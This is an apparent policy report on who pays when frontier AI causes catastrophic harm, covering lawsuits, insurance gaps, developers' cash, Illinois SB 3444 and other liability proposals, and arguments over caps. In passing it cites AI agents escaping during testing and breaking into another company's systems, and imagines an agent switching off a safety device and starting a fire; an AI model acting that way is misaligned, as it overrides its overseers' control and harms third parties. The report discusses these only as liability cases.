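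In November, four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several smaller incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These plaintiffs are also asking for a court order. Private plaintiffs can't collect damages under this law, so neither lawsuit will decide how much a developer owes after its agents escape.

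State governments have more options. More than a dozen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the intrusion, and the eight states' lawsuits over ChatGPT also mention cybersecurity incidents, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*. But apparently nobody has yet sued OpenAI for the damage to Hugging Face. Such a case could take years and would probably settle before a judge decided the difficult questions.

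### What insurers will pay for

Insurance could add to what victims collect, but probably not by much after a catastrophe. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might be unable to cover one. It also said it might be unable to buy some AI cover at a reasonable price, or at all, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have a reason to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, because shareholders may sue over omissions, but this warning is consistent with what insurers are doing.

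Most companies have general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for these policies in 49 states by mid-2026. Insurers have not yet added such exclusions to most policies, so many companies may still be covered for AI accidents that their insurers never considered. A policy worded to exclude claims "arising out of" AI output could leave a company uncovered even for an accident in which AI played only a small part.

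Cyber insurance covers losses such as stolen data and interrupted computer systems. It usually excludes injuries and physical damage, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. If an AI-written attack on a power grid started a fire, the general policy might exclude the fire because AI was involved, and the cyber policy might exclude it because the damage was physical.

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, but these also have gaps. Some cover only a named model used for a declared purpose, so they would be of little help if an agent did something nobody had planned. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain, which could rule out every frontier model.

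Insurers may also refuse to pay for a developer's wilful wrongdoing, which California law doesn't let them cover. If victims proved that OpenAI's managers had deliberately let agents attack another company, the victims might win a larger award but be unable to collect from the insurer.

### What the developers own

Anthropic is the easiest of the specialised AI developers to assess because it sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which includes stock options and other shares promised to employees. Without them, it is about $1.1 trillion, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.31 billion in record IPO, largest stock-market debut ever*.

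The company's cash is a better guide to what victims could collect, because a disaster would probably make the share price collapse. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It then sold 956,351,354 new shares, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. At $83 each, they raised about $79 billion. (The rest of the $81 billion in the headlines went to existing shareholders who sold stock.) A private sale of shares raised another $26 billion. After fees, the total is about $235 billion, minus anything the company has spent since June.

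Anthropic also reported a loss of about $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but this makes it sound much poorer than it is, because most of the loss used up no cash. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, $72 billion was an accounting charge from revaluing notes and other financing agreements. Business Today, however, attributes the loss mainly to computing costs.

Victims might have to share the $235 billion with Anthropic's suppliers. The company has promised to pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion for cloud computing over the coming years, even if it doesn't use the service. Suppose Anthropic caused the $500 billion accident and went bankrupt. If these three suppliers claimed the full $252 billion alongside the victims, the victims would get about $156 billion. If the suppliers resold half of the computing power and claimed only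 the other half, the victims would get about $188 billion. Claims from Anthropic's other suppliers and bondholders would reduce these amounts further.

Google and Meta own AI laboratories but get most of their revenue from advertising. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended 2025 with about $127 billion in cash and securities and earned about $132 billion that year. Meta had about $82 billion and earned about $60 billion. Meta also agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a dispute over children's safety (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*), which shows that it can absorb a large claim.

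Victims could probably reach most of this money. The November lawsuit names Google LLC, which runs the advertising business, and Meta Platforms, the parent company. If either group later moved its AI work into a thinly funded subsidiary, victims would have a harder time reaching it.

The company once called xAI now belongs to SpaceX, and the November lawsuit names two companies called SpaceX Super Intelligence. If the company at fault is a subsidiary, victims could not automatically claim the money SpaceX earns from rockets and satellites. They would have to show that the parent was also at fault or persuade a court to pierce the corporate veil. SpaceX's stock market listing in June valued it at $1.77 trillion but raised less than Anthropic's.

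OpenAI is the hardest to assess. It has delayed its stock market listing over safety concerns, so it has not had to publish accounts like Anthropic's.

### What investors lose

If Anthropic caused the $500 billion accident, someone who had bought 100 shares at $83 would lose $8,300 and owe nothing more. The same rule protects Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which took part in the private share sale. Google and Microsoft might collect some of Anthropic's remaining money, because it also owes them payments as suppliers.

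Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $260 million of stock in the offering and keep shares worth more than $18 billion. After the accident, each founder could lose the $18 billion but would keep the $260 million, unless personally at fault.

Anthropic's founders would not be liable just because they control the company. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), they hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share owned by a separate limited liability company (LLC). Victims wouldn't have a claim against the LLC just because it holds those votes, either.

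Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as its shareholders' profits. This does not give accident victims a claim against the shareholders. OpenAI's main company has the same legal form.

### The largest harm each developer could pay for

A company can sometimes pay more than the cash it holds by borrowing against future profits. Suppose Alphabet paid victims $66 billion a year for ten years, which is half of its 2025 profit. At an interest rate of 7%, those payments would be worth about $460 billion today. Those payments and Alphabet's cash would together cover about $590 billion of harm. The same calculation for Meta gives about $290 billion. Both companies would probably have to cut their spending on data centres to pay this much.

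Anthropic earns much less profit, so the estimate of what it could pay depends mainly on its $235 billion in cash. It has committed to spending more than $70 billion on computing over the next twelve months. If it set that much aside in case its customers left after the accident, it would have about $165 billion left to pay victims.

| Developer | Largest harm it could pay for in full | Basis for the estimate |
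|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | About $590 billion | Cash plus half of its profits for ten years |
| Meta | About $290 billion | Cash plus half of its profits for ten years |
| Anthropic | About $165 billion | Cash after its share sale, less a year of computing commitments |
| OpenAI | Perhaps $130 billion | Assumes it has as much cash as Anthropic had in June |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Perhaps $80 billion | Roughly the most it could have raised in its June listing |

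The last two rows are little more than guesses. SpaceX might be able to pay considerably more by selling new shares, since its rocket and satellite businesses could keep operating after an AI accident. But it might pay much less if only an AI subsidiary were liable.

On these estimates, only Alphabet could pay for the $500 billion accident, and it would need about eight years to do so. Each of the five companies could pay for a $10 billion accident. For accidents between these amounts, victims' chances of being paid in full would depend heavily on which company had harmed them.

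The estimates for Anthropic and OpenAI are also less reliable than those for Google and Meta, because a court or the government might order a developer to stop selling its models after a serious accident. Google and Meta would still have their advertising income, but Anthropic and OpenAI would lose most of their revenue as the claims arrived.

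## Which legal limits on AI developers' liability have been proposed, and what became of them?

Alphabet could pay for a far larger disaster than Anthropic could, but the law determines whether it would have to. A 2026 Illinois bill would have excused frontier AI developers from paying anything for some of the worst disasters. The bill stalled, and no American legislature appears to have passed a similar limit. Members of Congress, the White House and at least one scholar have proposed narrower ones.

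### The Illinois immunity bill

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, on February 4, 2026. Under the bill, a developer that met certain conditions would not be liable for "critical harms". A critical harm is at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must also either involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or result from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

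To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model. When it released the model, it must have published a report summarising its test results and how it dealt with any risks it found.

This is an immunity, which works very differently from a cap. Suppose a company with $50 billion carelessly releases a model that damages other people's property without human involvement. The table shows what the company would pay under ordinary negligence law, under a hypothetical $1 billion cap and under SB 3444.

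| Damage | No limit | $1 billion cap | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $50 billion | $50 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $500 billion | $50 billion | $1 billion | $0 |

Unlike a cap, SB 3444 can let a developer pay less because it did more damage. After an accident close to the threshold, the developer would argue that the damage was worse than the victims claimed. Before the accident, it would have a reason not to install a shutdown system that reduced the damage from $1.1 billion to $0.9 billion, because it would then owe $0.9 billion in compensation instead of nothing.

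Under SB 3444, harm from separate incidents might together count as a critical harm. California's SB 53 counts only harm from a single incident, but SB 3444's definition doesn't contain those words. If an AI agent stole $10,000 from each of 100,000 people, the developer could argue that the thefts added up to a critical harm and that it owed the victims nothing. A court might reject this reading, but the first victim to sue would still face the argument.

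#### Who would have gained

A developer that takes reasonable care already owes nothing under negligence law. The immunity would spare it some legal costs, the risk that a jury wrongly finds it negligent, and any strict liability a court might impose. A developer that was careless but not reckless would gain much more, because it would otherwise owe full damages.

Recklessness usually means knowingly ignoring a serious risk. A developer that never looked hard for a danger might therefore keep the immunity, while one that found the danger and released the model anyway would lose it. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), the law professor Anat Lior says that the bill sets the bar "very low", since a company's state of mind doesn't typically matter when it does something highly dangerous. That is true where courts apply strict liability, but they haven't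 yet applied it to frontier AI. The more relevant comparison is with negligence, which still holds developers to a much higher standard than recklessness does.

The immunity also has surprising gaps. If a criminal used a model to write software and then directed an attack on a power grid himself, the developer would have no immunity, because a human was involved. If he used the same model to help make a biological weapon, the developer would be immune. If a power company's AI agent shut off a safety device on its own and started a fire, the developer would be immune only if the fire killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage, and only if the agent's conduct would have been a crime for a human. Even then, residents could sue the power company, because the bill protects only developers.

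An Illinois statute also wouldn't protect a developer everywhere. When an accident harms people in several states, courts often apply the law of the state where each person was hurt. Illinois has a little under 4% of the U.S. population, so if the $500 billion accident spread its damage evenly across the country, SB 3444 might have removed less than $20 billion of the claims.

#### What the developer would have to do

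The safety protocol would have to summarise how the developer tests its models, what risk thresholds it uses, how it reduces risks and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The bill sets no minimum standard for any of these. The developer would have to state "whether and how" it uses outside assessors, but if it uses none, it could comply by saying so. It could also remove trade secrets and security details from the published version, and no regulator would have to approve the protocol. The nuclear, oil and vaccine laws all require more in return for limiting liability.

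A new model would need neither a protocol nor a report if the developer didn't reasonably foresee that it would differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the safety rules in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency test its models and publish information about the results. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all signed the European code in 2025, so they could probably have qualified without doing much more.

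The developer must have followed its protocol "prior to the release" of the model. Read literally, this would let a company promise to monitor its model for misuse, stop a week after release, and keep the immunity as long as stopping wasn't reckless. It is less clear whether the immunity would apply if a model escaped during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July, because the developer wouldn't yet have published the report due at release.

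Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that the exchange was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for meeting very weak requirements.

### OpenAI backs the bill and then backs away

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in the spring of 2026. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The company also wanted states to adopt similar safety rules that could become the basis for a national law. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reports that OpenAI also wanted Illinois to penalise developers for noncompliance much as California and New York do, although SB 3444 contained no such penalties.

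Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It wanted to combine transparency with accountability and supported another bill, SB 3261, which would require safety plans, independent audits and incident reports. According to Munis, SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

In May OpenAI changed its position. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer, who told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help to coordinate safety rules across the country, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbour for support.

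That explanation is hard to reconcile with the text of the bill, which doesn't require developers to publish anything. Publishing the protocol and the report is only a condition for immunity. If the immunity were removed, a developer could ignore the bill and lose nothing, so the bill would contain very little for OpenAI to support. OpenAI may have expected legislators to add duties and penalties later, as its statement to CBS News suggests. But according to Transformer, the bill's sponsor had described it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

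The bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), records no vote on it. The Senate set a committee deadline of March 27, extended it three times, and on May 22 sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee, which decides where bills go next. In July, the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it in committee. Legislators could in theory revive it until their term ends in January 2027, but it has lost its most prominent supporter.

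Illinois instead passed SB 315, a later version of the bill that Anthropic had supported. OpenAI also endorsed it. Governor J. B. Pritzker signed it in July (Zimmermann 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the transparency reports and annual outside audits begin a year later, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

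Only state officials can enforce SB 315, so someone harmed by an AI model can't sue a developer just for violating the law. They could still sue for negligence, and an audit showing that the developer had ignored its own safety plan could help their case as evidence. SB 3444, by contrast, would have let developers use their safety paperwork to defeat a lawsuit.

### Protection in return for a private certificate

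The policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) proposed requiring more of developers in return for legal protection in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. He thinks an ordinary government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI, so he would have the government authorise private bodies to set safety standards and check whether developers meet them. Developers could choose whether to take part, and those that met the "heightened standard of care" would get immunity from tort claims over users' misuse of their models.

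Several private bodies would compete, each with its own standards, costs and methods of inspection. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient one. Ball proposed in his newsletter that the government periodically review the private bodies and revoke the licence of any that behaved negligently, for instance by ignoring violations. Developers would lose the protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

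Unlike Illinois's SB 3444, Ball's immunity would have no minimum amount of harm, so it would apply to a $5,000 fraud as well as to a disaster. It would also cover misuse by criminals who direct an attack themselves, which SB 3444 covers only if they use one of the listed weapons. But it would be narrower than SB 3444 in covering only misuse by users. OpenAI would still be liable if its agents escaped from a test, and probably also if an agent malfunctioned while a power company was using it properly.

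In the earlier example of a criminal's $10 billion attack on the power grid, a developer that was 30% to blame could owe either $3 billion or the full $10 billion, depending on the state. With a certificate, it would owe nothing. Certification might make such an attack less likely, but it wouldn't help victims get paid afterwards.

Ball limits the protection to tort law because he is mainly concerned with physical harm and property loss. Certified developers would still be liable under civil rights and consumer protection laws, and robots and self-driving cars would stay under existing law. He would also have the private bodies inspect the whole company rather than individual models, because developers update their models constantly and any definition of a frontier model soon goes out of date.

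#### California's version loses the protection

California came close to limiting AI developers' liability. In 2025 Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813, under which the state attorney general would have approved private organisations to certify AI systems. Certified developers would have had what the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield", an affirmative defence against some civil claims. This means they could have avoided liability by proving that they had a certificate, even if the victim had proved the rest of the case.

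*SB 813* (2026), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the January 2026 version, names Fathom as the bill's sponsor. Fathom is a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal. That version would have created a state commission on AI standards, and the private certifiers had become "independent verification organizations". The bill became law on September 9, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

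The final law appears to have dropped the protection from lawsuits. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes a voluntary system, starting on January 1, in which independent organisations assess AI models and working groups help to identify safety standards. Its summary doesn't mention a legal defence, which it probably would if the law still contained one, since the defence was the main reason for a developer to take part.

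A good assessment might still help a developer persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. But the victim could argue that the assessment was superficial or that the developer should have done more. Under the 2025 version, the certificate could have ended some cases before a jury reached that question.

Other states may copy the verification system without the liability shield. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme for independent verification organisations in 2026, Transformer reports. In *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California’s AI rules*, published by the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman says that such state laws could produce a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal".

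### Federal proposals

Developers would gain more from a federal limit, because Congress can override tort law in every state. In the same article, Ball calls a federal liability standard the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry. It would protect developers who followed technical standards from most liability, and he thinks OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and even Meta could agree on one.

The first serious federal bill, the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, was much more limited. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced it in June 2025. It would give a developer immunity from civil claims over its product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, used the product to serve a client. If a doctor relied on an AI system that misread a scan, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer.

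In return, the developer would have to publish a description of the model and the main instructions that shape its behaviour. It would also have to tell professionals about the model's known weaknesses and the tasks it suits. It would have 30 days to update this information after releasing a new version or discovering a new kind of failure. The developer would lose the immunity if it acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct.

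The RISE Act assumes that a trained person can catch the model's mistakes before they harm anyone. That makes some sense for a doctor reading a scan. It has little to do with the cases in which a frontier developer might owe hundreds of billions of dollars, such as a criminal making a weapon or an agent escaping from a test, because these don't involve a licensed professional using the model to serve a client. The bill apparently never left committee.

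In March 2026 the White House recommended a broader limit, asking Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. If "penalise" includes ordering a developer to pay damages, developers would get much the same protection from misuse claims as under Ball's plan, but without needing a certificate. If it means only fines and prosecutions, victims could still sue. Congress would have to define the term in a statute.

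Several bills in Congress would instead make developers easier to sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims bring federal claims over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft of a national AI law would allow similar claims. In the House, Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue.

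Trahan also worked with Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, on a broader safety bill. Transformer described their June draft in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. By July they had introduced it as the Frontier Act, which would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. This power could prevent harm too large for any company to pay for, but it wouldn't compensate anyone if the government acted too late.

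Anthropic began promoting its own federal safety bill in October 2026. Its definition of a catastrophe is close to the one in SB 3444, which identified the harms that the largest developers wouldn't have to pay for. Anthropic's bill instead uses its definition to help identify the dangers that those developers should have to guard against.

### Proposals for strict liability

Some proposals would remove the victim's need to prove carelessness. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, published a model bill for legislatures that would make AI developers strictly liable. Munis reports that Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. Rhode Island's 2025 bill proposed making developers strictly liable to people who weren't using the model, if the model did something that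 would be negligent or deliberately wrongful for a human and the user neither intended nor could have foreseen that conduct.

Under that wording, the residents whose neighbourhood burned down after an AI agent switched off a safety device could sue the developer without showing what it should have done differently during training. The wording wouldn't help the victims of a criminal who used a model to attack a power grid, because the criminal intended the harm.

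Another Illinois bill, HB 5044, would treat chatbots as products and let courts hold their providers strictly liable for the harm they cause (EPIC, 2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit, drafted the text on which the bill is based and supported the bill at a committee hearing in May. Illinois legislators were therefore considering strict liability for chatbot providers, even when only one person is injured, at the same time as immunity for developers whose frontier models kill a hundred people.

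Strict liability makes claims easier to win, but it doesn't give the developer any more money to pay them.

### The European Union removes a cap

The European Union has gone furthest in rejecting limits. Its first Product Liability Directive, from 1985, made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It also let member countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ecus (the euro's predecessor). Germany set its cap at €85 million.

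Suppose a defect in a widely sold machine injured 10,000 people in Germany, and each lost €50,000. Their claims would total €500 million, but under the cap they would share €85 million, or €8,500 each. They could claim the rest under German negligence law, which had no such cap, but only by showing that the manufacturer was at fault.

The EU replaced this law with a new directive in 2024. Member countries may no longer cap a company's liability under the directive or enforce a contract that excludes it. In the example, the manufacturer would owe the full €500 million without any proof of fault. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, so the old rules still cover earlier ones. A major update can count as a new product, which matters for AI because developers often change their models after release.

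The new directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, while American courts have not settled whether software is one. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

Victims still have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If a case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult, victims may need to show only that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the damage. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

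The directive also differs from the law in many American states by not reducing a company's liability when someone else helped cause the damage. If a missing safeguard made a model defective, and a criminal used the model to start a fire, injured residents could recover full compensation from the developer, which could then try to get some of the money back from the criminal.

The directive leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, so it wouldn't help a company whose servers an AI agent had broken into. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not a restaurant's lost income during a blackout. A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, unless the country has removed this defence. This defence could matter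 a great deal for frontier models, because developers often can't explain why these models behave as they do.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over AI harms under national negligence laws. It abandoned the proposal in 2025. Victims whose losses fall outside the product directive therefore still depend on each country's laws, which may contain their own limits.

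### Where the measures stood in December 2026

| Measure | Effect on liability | Main conditions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Immunity for critical harms | Published safety protocol and report; no intent or recklessness | Stalled in committee since May |
| Illinois SB 315 | No new right for victims to sue | Safety plans and annual outside audits | Signed in July; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
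| Ball's proposal | Immunity for users' misuse | Certificate from an authorised private body | Not law; inspired a weaker California statute |
| California SB 813 | Apparently none; the 2025 version offered a defence | Voluntary outside assessment | Signed in September; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| RISE Act | Immunity when licensed professionals use AI | Published documentation; no recklessness | Apparently still in committee |
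| White House recommendation | No state penalties for others' unlawful use | None | Needs an act of Congress |
| AI LEAD Act | Federal right to sue over defective AI | Victim proves a defect or another listed failure | Not passed |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Strict liability for developers | No proof of carelessness | Model text for legislatures |
| Illinois HB 5044 | Strict liability for chatbot providers | Chatbot caused the harm | Committee hearing in May |
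| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defects, with no national caps | Victim shows a defect, sometimes with the help of a presumption | Covers products marketed after December 9, 2026 |

The federal bills will expire if they don't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Their supporters would then have to introduce them again.

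## Do the reasons given for capping liability hold for AI developers?

Congress capped nuclear operators' liability largely because the industry said that private investors would not fund nuclear power without a cap. Supporters of similar limits for AI developers can use the same argument, and they have others about lost benefits, misuse, unpredictable courts and foreign rivals.

### Will private money stay away?

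In the 1950s, there was a serious argument that companies would not build nuclear reactors without a cap on liability. A vice-president of Westinghouse, which later became the largest maker of reactors, testified that his company would not build even a test reactor without protection from public claims, according to Multinational Monitor (1986). Companies were asking insurers for $50–100 million of cover, but *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* estimates that the whole market could then offer at most $20 million for any one risk. A 1957 government study put the property damage from a catastrophic accident at $7 billion, according to *Price-Anderson Act (1957)*, so $20 million would have covered about 0.3% of it.

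People kept making this argument after the 1950s. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323* (1974), a memo to President Ford, called the threat of enormous claims a major, "if not fatal", obstacle to nuclear growth. The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021) still says that suppliers would be extremely reluctant to do nuclear work for the government without the Act. Both wanted to keep the Act, so they had reason to exaggerate, but companies really were holding back in the 1950s.

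Dean Ball gives the best modern version of the argument in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He points out that many innovative industries have had some protection from lawsuits. Software has had it without a statute, because most tort law concerns physical harm and users waive their claims. If courts stop protecting software, past investment may not predict future investment.

Anthropic's prospectus warned investors about lawsuits and the limits of insurance. They still paid more than $107 billion for shares, including the private sale, at a price above the company's target range, according to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). Business Today reports that Anthropic has also committed to spending more than $450 billion on computing by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045.

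The large technology companies have other businesses to lose, as General Electric did in 1957, yet they are spending even more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

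Investors have doubts about this spending. The four companies lost about $900 billion of market value in one day in late October. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) attributes the fall to worries about cash flow, returns and Google's slowing search business, and doesn't mention accident claims.

A cap would be worth fairly little to investors unless the danger were large. Anthropic has about $235 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a $10 billion cap would save it up to $225 billion in the $500 billion accident. If the chance of that accident is 0.2% a year, the cap is worth an average of $450 million a year, or about 1.4% of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it earned in the first half of 2026. If the chance is 2%, the cap is worth $4.5 billion a year, or 14% of revenue, which might well affect investment. But the average harm to the public would then be $10 billion a year,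 and it might be better if investment slowed down.

The boom in AI investment is evidence that developers don't need a liability cap on top of the limited liability that already protects their investors. Because investors have that protection, the boom doesn't show that they would accept personal liability, and it is little help in deciding whether shareholders should keep limited liability.

### Benefits that developers can't charge for

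If a drug company uses an AI model to find a cure, patients may gain far more than the developer earns in fees. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that developers who pay for all the harm they do, but capture only part of the benefit, will give up projects that would have been good for society. They think strict liability is more likely to have this effect than negligence.

Suppose a developer would earn $2 billion from a new model, and other people would gain $5 billion that it couldn't charge them for. The model has a 1% chance of causing $300 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $3 billion. Releasing it would be worth $4 billion to society. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion, so it wouldn't release the model. A $100 billion cap would reduce its expected damages to $1 billion, so it would release the model.

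Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the government should subsidise the benefits instead. A prize or grant of a little over $1 billion would also persuade this developer to release the model, and victims would keep their full claims.

The subsidy has a bigger advantage if the developer can make the model safer. Suppose safeguards costing $0.8 billion would reduce the chance of an accident by two-thirds. With full liability, they would save the developer $2 billion in expected damages, so it would pay for them. It would then make a profit of $0.2 billion and release the model without any subsidy. Under the cap, the safeguards would save it only about $0.7 billion, less than they cost, so it would release the model without them.

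A cap also rewards developers for the danger of their models rather than their usefulness. A developer whose medical model helps millions of people and endangers nobody gains nothing from the cap, while one whose model is equally useful but much more dangerous gains a great deal.

Officials awarding subsidies may not know which models will do the most good, and companies will lobby for the money. Weil accepts that a limit on liability could make sense if the benefit to outsiders lost because of liability exceeded the harm it prevented, and if the government had no better way to reward that benefit. Nobody seems to have shown that either condition holds for frontier AI. The cap in the example also costs victims $2 billion on average, though that cost would never appear in a budget.

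### Tools that other people misuse

The AI researcher Andrew Ng compares an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argues that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too weak to be useful. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes him in an attack on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) reports that Amin Vahdat, Google's infrastructure chief, made a similar comparison with computer manufacturers at a conference in December 2026.

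Ng is right that liability for every harmful use would be ruinous, but a cap wouldn't solve the problem. A motor maker with a $10 billion cap could still owe up to $10 billion each time somebody built a bomb with its motor. Ng objects to blaming the manufacturer at all, and the rules on fault and causation decide whether it is liable.

Negligence law already protects the maker of a motor used in a bomb. The bomb's victims would probably lose a claim against the maker, because a motor works the same way in a bomb as in a blender and the maker can't watch what customers do with it.

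An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers is in a different position, because it can refuse dangerous requests and cut off suspicious users. It still shouldn't be liable when a criminal uses the model to correct the spelling in a ransom note, since any word processor could have done the same. Its excuse is much weaker if it released the model without safeguards after its own tests showed that the model could find flaws in power-grid software. Ng's comparison fits better when anyone can download and alter the model.

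In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil draws a similar distinction between AI and guns. Nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas AI developers are working on safeguards that block some uses and allow others. In 2005, Congress protected gun makers from claims over crimes committed with their products, which Weil attributes mainly to the politics of gun control.

He also thinks developers have less to fear from current law than Ng's example implies. After a road accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer had done the usual tests, not whether it should have released such a model. A developer that had done those tests would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew users could get around the safeguards.

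Ng's argument is stronger against strict liability, which would expose developers to more claims over misuse. But the strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities covers only foreseeable harm that results from what makes the activity dangerous. If legislators think it would still cover too much, they can write clearer rules on causation or exempt particular kinds of misuse without capping what a developer owes when it is to blame.

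### Juries and fifty states

Ball compares tort lawsuits to a casino, where a few lucky people win large sums. He points out that judges, juries and scholars built most of modern product liability law without a vote in any legislature. Developers could therefore defeat liability bills in all fifty states and still lose in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues share some of these concerns. They expect states to differ over AI misuse and note that jurors may not understand the technology. The experts who could explain it often have professional or social ties to the developers.

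A cap limits how much a developer can owe but does little to make the outcome easier to predict. In the earlier example of an attack on a power grid, the developer owed $3 billion in some states and $10 billion in others, and a $10 billion cap wouldn't change either figure. Congress could remove the difference by passing one national rule for dividing damages, without limiting them. From the New World proposes that federal law override state law, mainly to separate researchers' liability from users', and that wouldn't require a cap either.

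Weil argues that strict liability would also simplify trials, because the jury wouldn't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. The jury would still have to decide what caused the harm and the amount of damages. He adds that regulators face equally hard technical questions and have to answer them before anyone has seen how a system fails.

In their comments on a state report about AI, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) accept that excessive litigation is a reasonable worry. They think it is worst in fields such as health care, where people often suffer injuries even when everyone has been careful, and least troubling for extreme harms, which are rare and easy to recognise. A cap therefore suits the problem poorly, because it limits the rare enormous claims but not the thousands of ordinary ones.

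A commenter on Ball's essay pointed out that legal costs usually burden an injured person more than a developer. Cheaper legal procedures would help both, but a liability cap would help only the developer.

### Rival countries

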